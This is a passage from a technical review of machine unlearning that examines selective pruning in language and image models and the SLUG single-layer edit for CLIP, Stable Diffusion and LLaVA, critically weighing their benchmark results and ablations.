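Other work suggests the opposite. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (2024) argues that information stored in a single neuron is lost when dropout switches off that neuron, but can be recovered if a suitable code spreads it over many neurons. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that dropout cut the number of features in small networks by up to half. It explains that each feature takes up several neurons to protect against dropout, which leaves room for fewer features.

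The most relevant evidence from language models concerns facts. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trained versions of BERT, a masked-word model like RoBERTa, with and without dropout. They used two editing methods to change stored facts. One, MEND, succeeded more often in the model without dropout, and the other worked about equally well in both. The researchers suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, so an editing method has to change more of the model.

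These results may be compatible with the pruning experiments. If a model has five copies of some coding ability, all five are probably more active on code than on general text, so selective pruning can remove them all. Separating two skills depends on whether each neuron is used for one or both, while editing a single fact depends more on how many copies of it the model has. Dropout could therefore make skills easier to separate and facts harder to change, although no experiment here tests both in the same model.

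The larger weakness in the comparison is that Pythia, the only one of the four models without dropout, also differs from the others in other ways. OPT uses a different activation function in its feed-forward layers. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which is about 10% code, whereas *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open training corpus, lists the parts of the Pile that Meta used for OPT, and GitHub is not among them. A model trained on a lot of code might well use more of the same neurons for code and prose.

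It isn't clear that dropout even acted on the neurons that selective pruning targets. The published settings for OPT-1.3B once had a separate entry for dropout on these inner feed-forward activations, but it was set to 0.0. A user proposed deleting it as unused in *Remove unused `activation_dropout`*. The released settings may not match those Meta used in training, but if they do, dropout never switched off individual feed-forward neurons in OPT, and any effect on their specialisation must have been indirect.

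In the table, Pythia's attention neurons gave the largest gap of the four models, and OPT's gave the smallest. Dropout in feed-forward blocks doesn't obviously explain why OPT's attention neurons are so much less selective.

A fair test would run selective pruning on two versions of one model that differ only in dropout, to separate the effect of dropout from the other differences between Pythia and OPT. Liu, Bauer and Manning trained Pythia models of 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters at different dropout rates, and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) compares versions of Pythia-160M with and without dropout for a different purpose.

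### Toxic comments

Pochinkov and Schoots compared selective pruning with an existing method on toxic language. They used online comments that human raters had scored for toxicity, with the most toxic as the forget set and the civil ones as the retain set. They then had each model generate 1,000 comments after a provocative opening phrase and counted the toxic ones with an automatic classifier.

| Model | Toxic comments, before → after | WikiText perplexity, before → after | MMLU accuracy, before → after |
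|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 3.5% → 0.3% | 18.0 → 18.5 | Not tested |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.5% → 0.1% | 16.7 → 17.7 | Not tested |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.5% → 0.0% | 7.90 → 7.94 | 33.6% → 33.0% |

For GPT-2 Large, the researchers pruned 6.5% of the attention neurons, stopping when perplexity on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.5. They chose that limit to match task arithmetic, a method that fine-tunes a model on toxic text and then subtracts the resulting change from the original parameters. Task arithmetic had reduced toxic comments from 4.8% to 0.8% with the same rise in perplexity. The two methods look about equally effective, but a close comparison isn't possible because the starting figures differ for what should be the same model. A practical advantage of selective pruning is that nobody has to train a more toxic model first.

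All the starting rates are low. In Llama 2 7B, the fall from 1.5% to 0.0% means that 15 of 1,000 comments were toxic before pruning and none were afterwards. A true rate of 0.3% would still produce no toxic comments in a sample of 1,000 about one time in twenty. Pochinkov and Schoots changed the opening phrase for this model because the original one produced toxic comments less than 1% of the time. Someone trying to provoke the model would use far more than one phrase.

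Pruning lowered Llama 2's accuracy on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge, by a small 0.6 points. But the model had scored only 8.6 points above guessing beforehand, so the test had limited room to detect damage.

Pochinkov and Schoots pruned 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons in a single step. When they repeated the step, MMLU accuracy fell to 0% and perplexity rose above 100,000. The average toxicity score also rose, because the classifier was now rating gibberish. Pruning attention neurons alone didn't cause this collapse. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that the second step removed a few "critical" feed-forward neurons with very large activations, which affect how the model rescales its vectors between blocks. The score used to choose neurons doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't measure how much the whole model depends on each one.

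### Classes of images

Selective pruning also works on image classifiers. Pochinkov and Schoots used it to remove single classes from a classifier for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and compared it with six other approaches. The table shows retraining and the strongest competing method, selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set. The last column is the share of forgotten images that a membership test still identified as training data.

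| Class removed | Method | Accuracy on other classes | Accuracy on removed class | Flagged as training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | None | 89.8% | 93.9% | 98.6% |
| Rocket | Retraining | 90.1% | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| Rocket | Selective synaptic dampening | 88.9% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Rocket | Selective pruning | 89.4% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Mushroom | None | 89.8% | 94.7% | 92.8% |
| Mushroom | Retraining | 90.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
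| Mushroom | Selective synaptic dampening | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mushroom | Selective pruning | 89.5% | 3.0% | 2.8% |

Selective pruning preserved more accuracy on the other classes than any other method except retraining. For rockets, it also came closest to retraining on the membership test. For mushrooms, it was slightly less thorough, and the model still labelled 3% of the mushroom images correctly. These differences are small and come from only two classes, so they are weak evidence about which method is better in general. The membership test applies one rule to every image, so the objection to Forsaken's forgetting rate applies here too.

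Pruning does much less unintended damage here than in the code experiments. An image classifier has a separate output for each class, and rockets have little in common with most of the other 99 classes, whereas a language model uses grammar, logic and vocabulary for both code and prose.

### From broad skills to single facts

Most privacy and copyright requests concern something much narrower than programming. The code experiments don't show that pruning could remove one person's address, and doing so would probably be harder than removing coding ability.

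The score relies on averages over many tokens. A code neuron can be active again and again in a 100,000-token sample of code. A fact about one person may matter for only a few words in a sentence, so even a neuron devoted to it would barely affect the average over a large sample. Using only sentences that state the fact would help, but the neurons that respond to those sentences also respond to names, dates and other biographical writing. A good retain set would need sentences that are almost the same except for the fact. The Python experiment suggests that pruning becomes less selective when the forget and retain sets are similar, and Python is still a far broader target than a single fact.

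Pruning is also likely to affect related skills. In *Modularity in Transformers*, pruning for one subject lowered performance on related subjects too. That may be acceptable when removing a dangerous skill, because a developer might be glad to lose neighbouring skills, but for a privacy request it could mean losing facts about other people.

Researchers disagree about how concentrated even skills are. The five attention heads for mathematics suggest that some skills depend on very few parts of a model, but *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* finds that skills form distinct clusters in LLMs without the highly localised specialisation of some biological brains. Later methods score neurons for individual facts directly, which tests the question better than removing coding ability does.

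Pochinkov and Schoots also acknowledge that their method can remove a capability only if some dataset captures it neatly, and that no such dataset exists for many worrying capabilities. They don't know exactly what they removed along with code. The pruned model may have lost its knowledge of programming, or it may have lost the ability to handle text laid out like code, in which case it might still be able to explain an algorithm in plain English.

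### Did pruning erase the skill?

Pochinkov and Schoots guess that methods like theirs are more likely to remove a behaviour from a model than to hide it. This is somewhat plausible, because training a chatbot to refuse leaves knowledge that clever prompts can bring out, whereas pruning deletes a neuron's weights.

But pruning leaves the weights of all the other neurons in place, and the skill may be partly in them. In the experiments, code accuracy rose again during one-step pruning without any retraining, so at least some of the ability must have survived in the remaining neurons. *LLM Modularity* describes similar jumps and suggests that the pruning may have removed neurons that had been suppressing the concept of code.

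A relearning test would check the guess directly, but Pochinkov and Schoots left it to future work because of the cost of retraining LLMs. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* gives a reason to doubt the guess. In hundreds of small experiments with many unlearning methods, including switching off neurons, fine-tuning typically restored the lost ability almost immediately.

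## How SLUG chooses one layer and changes it

SLUG computes one gradient on the forget set and one on the retain set, then uses them to choose a single weight matrix and the direction to move it in. A short search determines how far to move it. Selective pruning, by contrast, uses no gradients and switches off neurons throughout a model. *Single Layer Single Gradient Unlearning* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2024) first described SLUG, and Cai and colleagues presented a revised version under its present name at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025.

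### CLIP and the two losses

SLUG's main test case is CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a vector of fixed length. Training brings an image's embedding close to that of its caption, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

To classify a photo with CLIP, a user writes a caption for each possible label and picks the caption whose embedding is most similar to the photo's. If the labels are celebrities' names, CLIP can name the person in the photo. Making CLIP forget someone therefore means breaking the match between the person's face and name.

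For each person, the forget set has roughly 1,000 to 6,000 captioned images from LAION-400M, the web dataset that these versions of CLIP were trained on. The retain set is one slice of the same dataset, with about 7,900 captioned images.

The retain loss is CLIP's own training loss, the contrastive loss. For N pairs with image embeddings vᵢ and text embeddings tᵢ, it is

L_retain = (1/2N) Σᵢ [ −log( exp(cos(vᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(vᵢ, tⱼ)/τ) ) − log( exp(cos(vᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(vⱼ, tᵢ)/τ) ) ]

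The first logarithm contains the probability of picking the right caption for image i from all N captions. The second contains the probability of picking the right image for caption i from all N images. The loss is low when both probabilities are high. The constant τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the probabilities.

The forget loss is simpler:

L_forget = 1 − cos(vᵢ, tᵢ)

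averaged over the forget set. It is near 0 when the face and the name match well, and it can't go above 2. Unlike the contrastive loss, it involves only true pairs, so it doesn't directly move an image relative to other captions. Cai and colleagues report that using the contrastive loss for forgetting as well made unlearning ineffective. One likely reason is that all the captions in a forget set are about the same person. The multiple-choice question then becomes which photo of Elon Musk goes with which caption about Elon Musk, and a model can get that wrong while still recognising him perfectly well.

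### Importance and alignment

Let g_f be the gradient of the forget loss with respect to one layer's weights θ_l, and g_r the gradient of the retain loss with respect to the same weights. SLUG gives each layer two scores:

Importance(l) = ‖g_f‖ / ‖θ_l‖

Alignment(l) = cos(g_f, g_r)

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. A layer has high importance if the forget loss is very sensitive to the layer's weights, relative to their size. Alignment is low if the weight changes that would raise the forget loss have little in common with those that would raise the retain loss.

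A short calculation shows why alignment matters. Unlearning has to raise the forget loss, so the edit adds λg_f to the layer, where λ is the step size. For a small step,

change in forget loss ≈ λ (g_f · g_f) = λ‖g_f‖²

change in retain loss ≈ λ (g_f · g_r) = λ‖g_f‖ ‖g_r‖ cos(g_f, g_r)

The forget loss always rises. The retain loss rises too if the alignment is positive, stays about the same if it is zero, and falls if it is negative. So if a layer's alignment is zero, SLUG can damage the unwanted match without damaging the rest, at least for small steps.

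Dividing the second change by the first gives the harm per unit of forgetting:

cos(g_f, g_r) × ‖g_r‖ / ‖g_f‖

The alignment score is only the cosine between the forget and retain gradients, so it ignores their lengths. Two layers can have the same alignment, yet changing one can do ten times as much harm because its retain gradient is ten times as long. *MUNBa* (2025), which treats unlearning as a bargain between the two losses, notes that the gradients can differ greatly in size as well as conflict in direction. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) instead ranks layers in LLMs by ‖g_f‖/‖g_r‖, the ratio of the forget gradient's length to the retain gradient's, which ignores direction.

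The calculation may also miss most of the damage from a larger step. CLIP has already trained on data like the retain set, using the same loss, so its average retain gradient may be small. The first-order change in the retain loss would then be small whatever the alignment, and most of the damage would come from the curvature of the loss, which neither score measures.

Cai and colleagues justify the importance score by linking it to Fisher information, a standard measure of how sensitive a model's predictions are to each parameter, but the link is loose. The usual approximation keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, where each entry is the average squared gradient over the examples. SLUG averages the gradients first and then takes the length of the result. If two examples have gradients of +3 and −3 for some weight, the Fisher entry is 9, but SLUG's average is 0. Fisher information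 also uses gradients of a log-probability, while SLUG uses gradients of one minus a cosine.

This may not matter much in practice. The edit moves the layer along the average gradient, so that gradient's length determines how much a small step can achieve. A weight with large gradients of opposite sign on different forget examples would have a high Fisher value but be of little use for this kind of edit.

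### A minus sign in the printed update

In the paper's text and pseudocode, the update appears as

θ_l ← θ_l − λg_f

Taken literally, this lowers the forget loss and strengthens the match between face and name. With the forget loss defined as one minus the cosine, the update that removes the match is

θ_l ← θ_l + λg_f

The minus sign is almost certainly a notation error. Minimizing the paper's overall objective, L_retain − α · L_forget, pushes the forget loss up, and the similarity between the target's face and name fell in the experiments. The preference for low alignment also makes sense only with a plus sign, because a step down the forget gradient would harm the retain set when the alignment is negative.

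The instructions in CSIPlab's *SLUG*, the public code repository, describe a step "along the forget gradients", which fits the plus sign. *RAZOR* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026), which presents a multi-layer successor to SLUG, uses the same forget loss for CLIP and states that forgetting means ascending its gradient. A program could still work correctly with a minus sign if it defined the forget loss as the cosine itself.

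### Which layers are worth trying

High importance and low alignment are both desirable, but the layer with the highest importance may not have the lowest alignment. Cai and colleagues avoid having to decide how much of one is worth how much of the other. They discard a layer only if some other layer beats it on both scores. The layers that remain form the Pareto front. Here is an invented example with four layers:

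| Layer | Importance | Alignment | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | Yes, no layer has higher importance |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | Yes, A has worse alignment and C has lower importance |
| C | 0.2 | 0.05 | Yes, no layer has lower alignment |
| D | 0.5 | 0.3 | No, B is better on both scores |

Layer D drops out because there is no reason to prefer it to B. The other three go on to the next stage.

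The front always includes the layer with the highest importance and the one with the lowest alignment, however bad their other score is. Layer C is therefore on the front even though the forget loss is barely sensitive to it. RAZOR combines the two scores into one number, essentially importance × (1 − alignment)^α, where α is a setting between 0 and 1. With α = 1, layer B scores 0.54, A 0.40, D 0.35 and C 0.19, so layer D, which is not on the front, ranks above C. A single number is easier to use, but someone has to choose α, and the ranking may depend on that choice.

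In CLIP, the front contains only a few of the tens or hundreds of candidate layers. To remove Elon Musk from ViT-B-32, a small version of CLIP, Cai and colleagues edited an attention output projection near the end of the image encoder. In the larger ViT-L-14, they edited the incoming weights of the image encoder's last feed-forward block. In EVA01-g-14, which is larger still, they edited an attention output projection in the text encoder.

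The SLUG paper suggests that such results show knowledge in neural networks to be more localised than people had thought. The scores alone can't establish this, because they identify where a small change breaks the match between a face and a name, which may not be where the model stores either one.

### How far to move

SLUG computes the forget gradient only once, at the original weights, so all the edits it tries for a layer lie on the same straight line and differ only in the step size λ.

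SLUG finds the step size by trial, because a gradient describes the loss only near the point where it was computed and can't predict how far along the line the model will stop recognising the person. For each layer on the front, SLUG starts with a step size λ of one-tenth of the layer's importance and measures forget accuracy on the target's pictures. While accuracy stays above zero, it keeps doubling λ. Once a step brings accuracy to zero, it repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest step known to be too small and the smallest known to be large enough.

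Layer B has an importance of 0.6, so its search starts at 0.06. Suppose that forgetting is complete from λ = 0.7 upwards:

| Trial | λ | Forget accuracy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | Above zero | Double |
| 2 | 0.12 | Above zero | Double |
| 3 | 0.24 | Above zero | Double |
| 4 | 0.48 | Above zero | Double |
| 5 | 0.96 | Zero | Midpoint of 0.48 and 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.72 | Zero | Midpoint of 0.48 and 0.72 |
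| 7 | 0.60 | Above zero | Midpoint of 0.60 and 0.72 |
| 8 | 0.66 | Above zero | Midpoint of 0.66 and 0.72 |
| 9 | 0.69 | Above zero | Midpoint of 0.69 and 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.705 | Zero | Stop |

After ten trials, the search is within 0.005 of the smallest step that works. Three steps (0.96, 0.72 and 0.705) brought forget accuracy to zero. SLUG keeps the one that leaves the highest accuracy on other images, which is normally the smallest.

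The search works only if larger steps make the model forget at least as much as smaller ones. Cai and colleagues plotted several layers and found that performance changed steadily in one direction as the step size λ grew. The starting value of λ is harder to justify, because a layer with a steep forget gradient should need a smaller step to reach the same loss, yet SLUG starts it with a larger one. Doubling λ usually makes up for a bad starting value, but ten trials can multiply λ by at most 512. If a layer needed a larger increase, the search would record a failure to forget.

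### The final choice

The search gives each layer on the front a best step, a forget accuracy and a test accuracy, which measures how well CLIP still classifies other images. SLUG picks the layer with the lowest forget accuracy and, if there is a tie, the one with the highest test accuracy. Suppose the searches end like this:

| Layer | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 56% |
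| B | 0% | 60% |
| C | 4% | 60% |

SLUG chooses layer B without using the importance and alignment scores again, so an error in those scores matters only if it keeps a good layer off the Pareto front.

SLUG compares forget accuracy first and uses test accuracy only to break ties. If B had ended with a forget accuracy of 0.1%, SLUG would have chosen A, even though A's test accuracy was four points lower. RAZOR instead looks for the step with the best overall trade-off between forgetting and retention.

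SLUG's search adjusts the step until forget accuracy reaches zero, so a reported forget accuracy of 0% shows little more than that the search succeeded. The accuracy the model keeps on other images is more informative, as are tests of forgetting that the search didn't use.

### From CLIP to Stable Diffusion and LLaVA

Many larger systems contain one of CLIP's encoders, and an edit to that encoder affects everything downstream of it.

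Stable Diffusion starts with pure noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by an embedding of the user's prompt from a CLIP text encoder. Cai and colleagues edit one layer of that encoder and leave the image-generating network unchanged. After the edit, the person's name produces a different embedding, which no longer leads the network to generate the right face.

For copyrighted characters such as Mickey Mouse, SLUG uses a forget set of 500 images of the character that Stable Diffusion itself generated. This avoids the need to find the original training pictures, which a developer may not have.

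LLaVA answers questions about pictures. A CLIP image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small network converts these into the same form as word embeddings, and an LLM processes them together with the user's question. SLUG edits one layer of the image encoder, so the LLM no longer receives vectors that identify the person being unlearned.

In both systems, the edit stops a signal before it reaches the part that produces the output. Stable Diffusion's drawing network keeps all its weights, including whatever allowed it to draw the person's face, and a different prompt might produce an embedding that still makes it draw that face. LLaVA's LLM also keeps everything it learned about the person from text, and a typed question that includes the person's name never passes through the image encoder. The edit therefore suppresses the knowledge in the system as a whole, even if the edited encoder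 has lost the match.

The edited layer makes up a small share of the parameters in these systems too. Cai and colleagues count 2.36 million of 983 million parameters in Stable Diffusion (0.24%) and 4.19 million of 7.06 billion in LLaVA (0.06%). The LLaVA percentage may be misleading, because most of LLaVA's parameters are in an LLM that SLUG never considers editing.

### Several targets at once

To remove several people, SLUG computes a forget gradient for each person at the original weights and runs a separate step search for each. It then edits the chosen layers in parallel. Cai and colleagues removed up to six people from CLIP this way, editing at most one layer per person.

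To remove Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg together from ViT-B-32, SLUG changed the output projection in attention block 9 of the image encoder for Musk and the one in block 11 for Zuckerberg. The 2024 version of the paper used block 11 to remove Musk alone. Changing either layer can therefore remove Musk from the same model. This helps keep edits separate, but it is further reason to doubt that the chosen layer is the only one that matters.

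Because each edit is in a separate layer, subtracting λg_f from one layer would restore one person and leave the other edits in place. But SLUG computes each gradient without accounting for the other edits. A change in block 9 alters the input to block 11, so a step size that was right for Zuckerberg alone may be slightly wrong once the edit for Musk is in place. The error could grow with the number of targets. Only a limited number of layers have both high importance and low alignment, so a company with thousands of deletion requests would soon have to use the same layer more than once.

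### What it costs

Iterative methods recompute the gradient after every update. Cai and colleagues compared SLUG with several of them, mostly using ten passes over the data. One was SalUn, which updates only the weights with large forget gradients, anywhere in the model. The table applies Cai and colleagues' formulas for the computation required to a forget set of 4,000 pairs and a retain set of 7,900.

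| Method | Passes over the data | Pairs processed for gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 10 over the forget set | 40,000 |
| Gradient ascent with fine-tuning | 10 over both sets | 119,000 |
| SalUn | 1 over the forget set, then 10 over both | 123,000 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 1 over both sets | 11,900 |
| SLUG | 1 over both sets | 11,900 |
| Training CLIP from scratch | 32 over about 400 million pairs | 12.8 billion |

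By this measure, SLUG takes about a tenth as much computation as SalUn and the same amount as selective synaptic dampening, which also needs only one pass.

The formulas leave out SLUG's search. Each trial tests the edited model on 2,500 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos, and takes 6.6 seconds. Running ten trials for each of three layers on the front means classifying 75,000 images, which takes a little over three minutes. Classifying an image takes less computation than computing a gradient, but the search could still take longer than SLUG's gradient computation. Testing on only 500 images would cut the time by about half but lower the final model's ImageNet accuracy by roughly one percentage point. Using all 50,000 would take about an hour and improve accuracy by less than a tenth of a point.

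The other methods also need extra computation to choose a learning rate, because each attempt repeats the whole unlearning run. In Cai and colleagues' tests of gradient ascent, one learning rate badly damaged the model, while a rate ten times smaller did far less harm. SLUG reuses the stored gradient, so trying another step size requires only a multiplication, an addition and a test.

SLUG also needs little storage. For Stable Diffusion, the gradients of the layers on the front took up 43 megabytes. On UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for removing artistic styles and objects from Stable Diffusion, SLUG had the shortest running time and the lowest combined use of memory and storage. SalUn's figures were on average about 13 times as high, and those of the closest competitor, SEOT, about 2.2 times as high. The comparison somewhat favours SLUG, because Cai and colleagues measured its memory use when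 it processed one example at a time and its speed when it processed 16 at a time, so a user couldn't get both figures in the same run.

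## What SLUG removed from image and vision-language models

### People and objects in CLIP

SLUG can stop CLIP from recognising a celebrity while doing little damage to the rest of the model. Cai and colleagues tested this with five people. Before the edit, CLIP ranked the right name first for 73.05% of their photos. Afterwards, the right name was never among its top five choices.

Cai and colleagues measured the damage from unlearning on ImageNet and on 100 people from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. They chose people who appear often in CLIP's training data. The table has two rows each for gradient ascent and SalUn because the researchers ran each method at two learning rates.

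| Method | Right name chosen | Right name in top five | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.05% | 92.22% | 60.12% | 61.38% |
| Gradient ascent, higher rate | 0% | 0% | 35.88% | 24.92% |
| Gradient ascent, lower rate | 0% | 4.91% | 60.03% | 53.86% |
| SalUn, higher rate | 0% | 0% | 55.45% | 26.11% |
| SalUn, lower rate | 3.33% | 15.69% | 60.26% | 55.81% |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 0% | 0% | 51.84% | 35.96% |
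| SLUG | 0% | 0% | 59.96% | 58.32% |

SLUG lowered CLIP's accuracy by 0.16 points on ImageNet and 3.06 points on CelebA. CelebA is the harder test because whatever lets CLIP name one celebrity probably helps it name others. Selective synaptic dampening lowered CLIP's accuracy on CelebA by 25 points.

SalUn came closer to SLUG than its first row suggests. At the lower learning rate, it scored only 2.5 points below SLUG on CelebA, although it forgot less thoroughly. SLUG also had a tuning advantage, because it searched for the best step size for each person, while SalUn was run at two fixed learning rates a factor of ten apart. A rate in between might have closed some of the gap.

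SLUG's ImageNet score isn't fully independent, because the search for a step size used 5% of the test images. This probably made little difference to the score, since the search tries only ten step sizes for each of a few layers and didn't use the other 95% of the images.

Cai and colleagues also used SLUG to remove seven ImageNet classes, one at a time, including castles, rifles and school buses. Accuracy on the removed class always fell to zero, while accuracy on the other classes fell by between 0.03 and 2.03 points. But the scores for the removed classes seem to come from very few photos. CLIP's accuracy on rifles before removal was 42.86%, which is three out of seven, and its scores on the other six classes before removal are also consistent with about ten photos per class.

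The SLUG researchers checked three of these edits for damage to similar objects. After SLUG removed CLIP's knowledge of revolvers, the model correctly classified 43.59% of images from related classes. There is no matching score from before the edit, so it isn't clear whether SLUG caused any of the errors.

### Whether SLUG forgets too much or too little

A forget score of zero may be too low. If CLIP ranked 100 names at random for a person's photo, the right name would be in the top five about 5% of the time. SLUG's 0% suggests that the edit pushes a person's photos away from their name, beyond just removing the association between them. Forsaken risks overshooting in a similar way.

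The best way to check would be to compare the edited model with one that never saw the person. Selvas-Sala, Kang and Gomez (2026), in *SALMUBench*, made this comparison possible for CLIP. They trained two models from scratch, one on about 400 million image-text pairs and the other on the same pairs plus 60,000 that linked invented people to private details such as phone numbers. They tested nine unlearning methods on the second model. SLUG wasn't among them, but one method, like SLUG, makes CLIP forget by directly lowering the cosine similarity between matching images and captions.

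| Measure | Model without the private details | Model with them | After lowering similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of pairs to forget | 0.142 | 0.322 | −0.429 |
| Similarity of pairs about other invented people | 0.143 | 0.321 | −0.420 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 63.3% | 63.8% | 61.5% |

ImageNet accuracy fell by only 2.3 points, yet the model lost its associations for people the edit was not supposed to affect. A good ImageNet score is therefore weak evidence that an edit was precise.

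SLUG makes a single update to one layer, so it may do far less harm than this method, and its CelebA score is some evidence of this. But CelebA only tests whether CLIP can name people, not whether removing one fact about a person also removes other facts about them. Selvas-Sala and colleagues test that separately.

Ranjan and colleagues found signs of the opposite problem, that SLUG removes too little. They showed CLIP images of a removed concept and had it choose between two captions, one for that concept and one for a concept it should have kept. A model that had lost the concept might choose correctly about half the time. After SLUG, CLIP chose correctly 67.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 68% on ImageNet. After RAZOR, which can edit several layers, it chose correctly 52.5% and 53.5% of the time. On images from LAION-400M, CLIP scored 48% after SLUG, so the removal looks complete there.

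These results don't contradict the zeros that Cai and colleagues report, because choosing between two captions is much easier than choosing among 100 names. An edit can weaken a match enough that the right name no longer ranks first among 100 but still ranks above a single alternative. Ranjan and colleagues designed RAZOR to improve on SLUG, though, so their comparison is not neutral.

### A random layer works too

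The most useful evidence on whether knowledge sits in one layer comes from an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method to see what it contributes. Cai and colleagues kept the single-gradient update but changed how they chose what to edit. In every row below except the first, CLIP's top choice was never the right name.

| What they edited | Right name in top five | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA accuracy |
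|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.22% | 60.12% | 61.38% |
| The layer SLUG chose | 0% | 59.96% | 58.32% |
| A random layer | 6.91% | 33.38% | 52.90% |
| The layer with the highest importance | 0% | 21.04% | 42.00% |
| The layer with the lowest alignment | 5.56% | 31.08% | 54.16% |
| Every layer on the Pareto front | 0% | 59.92% | 51.64% |
| Every layer | 0% | 59.70% | 53.74% |

If changing a random layer can make CLIP forget a person, then the forgetting doesn't show that the knowledge was stored in that layer. The signal passes through many layers before CLIP compares the image with the name, so a large enough disturbance in almost any of them will break the match, even if the knowledge is stored elsewhere.

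SLUG's chosen layer stands out because changing it does less damage to the model's other abilities. Changing a random layer lowered CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by almost 27 points, compared with 0.16 for SLUG's layer. The chosen layer may handle faces or names more separately from other things, which would be a weak kind of localisation, but other layers could still hold information about the person.

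Changing every layer barely reduced ImageNet accuracy either. A small change spread across the whole model seems to protect general ability about as well as a larger change to one well-chosen layer. The single-layer edit did better only on CelebA, by 4.6 points, so its advantage is mainly in preserving the model's ability to recognize other people's faces. Gradient ascent at the lower learning rate, which also changes the whole model, scored almost the same on CelebA as the edit to every layer.

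Cai and colleagues conclude from the ablation that choosing a good layer requires considering both importance and alignment. The layer with the highest importance did worse than a random one on both accuracy tests, and the layer with the lowest alignment did about as well as a random one.

But SLUG also tests the layers on the Pareto front before choosing one. Both of these poor choices are always on the front, so SLUG would have tested and rejected them. Much of its success may therefore come from this testing. A fairer control would test as many random layers as there are on the front and keep the best. If that worked nearly as well, the scores would mainly save time.

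### Styles and objects in Stable Diffusion

After SLUG removed Elon Musk from Stable Diffusion 2.1, prompts with his name produced pictures of electronic circuits. Other people and objects still looked normal in the examples Cai and colleagues show, whereas removing Musk with SalUn or another method, ESD, also spoiled pictures of Mark Zuckerberg. The UnlearnCanvas benchmark is better evidence than these few pictures.

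UnlearnCanvas uses a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned to draw 20 objects in 60 artistic styles. Cai and colleagues removed one style or object at a time, producing 80 edited models. The "removed" rows below give the share of images in which the unwanted style or object no longer appears, and the "kept" rows give accuracy on everything else. FID measures how far generated images are from a reference set, so lower is better.

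| Measure | SLUG | SalUn | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style removed | 86.29% | 86.26% | 98.58% |
| Other styles kept | 84.59% | 90.39% | 80.97% |
| Objects kept after removing a style | 88.43% | 95.08% | 93.96% |
| Object removed | 75.43% | 86.91% | 92.15% |
| Other objects kept | 77.50% | 96.35% | 55.78% |
| Styles kept after removing an object | 81.18% | 99.59% | 44.23% |
| FID | 75.97 | 61.05 | 65.55 |
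| Running time | 39 seconds | 667 seconds | 6,163 seconds |
| Memory | 3.61 GB | 30.8 GB | 17.8 GB |

SalUn tied with SLUG at removing styles and did better on all six other measures of quality. Objects that SLUG was meant to remove still appeared in about a quarter of the images. But SLUG had no score as bad as ESD's 44.23%, and it ran 17 times as fast as SalUn and used about an eighth of the memory.

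To combine all this into one number, Cai and colleagues use the "gap ratio", which measures how far a method is from the best score on each measure:

gap ratio = |score − best score| / best score

For example, ESD has the best score for removing a style, so SLUG's gap there is (98.58 − 86.29) / 98.58, or 0.12. Each method's average covers nine of these gaps: seven for the quality measures in the table, one for running time, and one for memory and storage together. SLUG has the lowest average of the ten methods at 0.15, and SalUn's is 2.78.

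The average gap depends almost entirely on the computing resources a method uses. An accuracy gap can't be larger than 1, but SalUn's gap for running time is 16. A method that matched SLUG's resource use and FID but scored 0% on all six accuracy measures would have an average gap of about 0.71, so it would still rank far ahead of SalUn.

Cai and colleagues also report the quality measures separately. On these, SalUn's average gap is 0.06 and SLUG's is 0.19, which puts SLUG fourth out of ten. SLUG may still be the better choice for someone who needs to process requests in seconds on a small graphics card, but the benchmark doesn't support the idea that it removes styles and objects more precisely than its rivals.

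Newer methods have widened the gap in quality over SLUG. SLUG averages 82.2% over the six accuracy measures, and SalUn 92.4%. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (2026) reports 95.8% for its own method.

There is little independent evidence about SLUG on Stable Diffusion. Ranjan and colleagues list six scores for SLUG on version 1.5, but all of them match the original paper's to two decimal places, so they are almost certainly copies. On the newer version 3, they report that SLUG removed styles 88.20% of the time and objects 85.44% of the time, compared with 99.40% and 98.80% for RAZOR. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) offers a more neutral test by comparing twelve methods under the same conditions, but it doesn't include SLUG.

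### People in LLaVA

Cai and colleagues removed knowledge of ten celebrities, one at a time, from LLaVA-1.5-7B. They showed the model 100 photos of each person and asked it to name them. Average accuracy fell from 99.5% to 2.8%, with final scores for individual celebrities between 0% and 7%. (The paper's formula counts misidentified photos, but the numbers make sense only as the share that LLaVA still identified.) In one example, the edited model described Taylor Swift simply as a woman.

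This is better evidence of forgetting than the zeros for CLIP. The step search used only ten photos per person, so at least 90 of the 100 test photos had no influence on the edit.

The damage was also larger than in CLIP:

| Benchmark | Before | Average after removing one person |
|---|---|---|
| MME perception | 1,481 | 1,296 |
| MME cognition | 324 | 313 |
| GQA (questions about images) | 61.3 | 60.2 |
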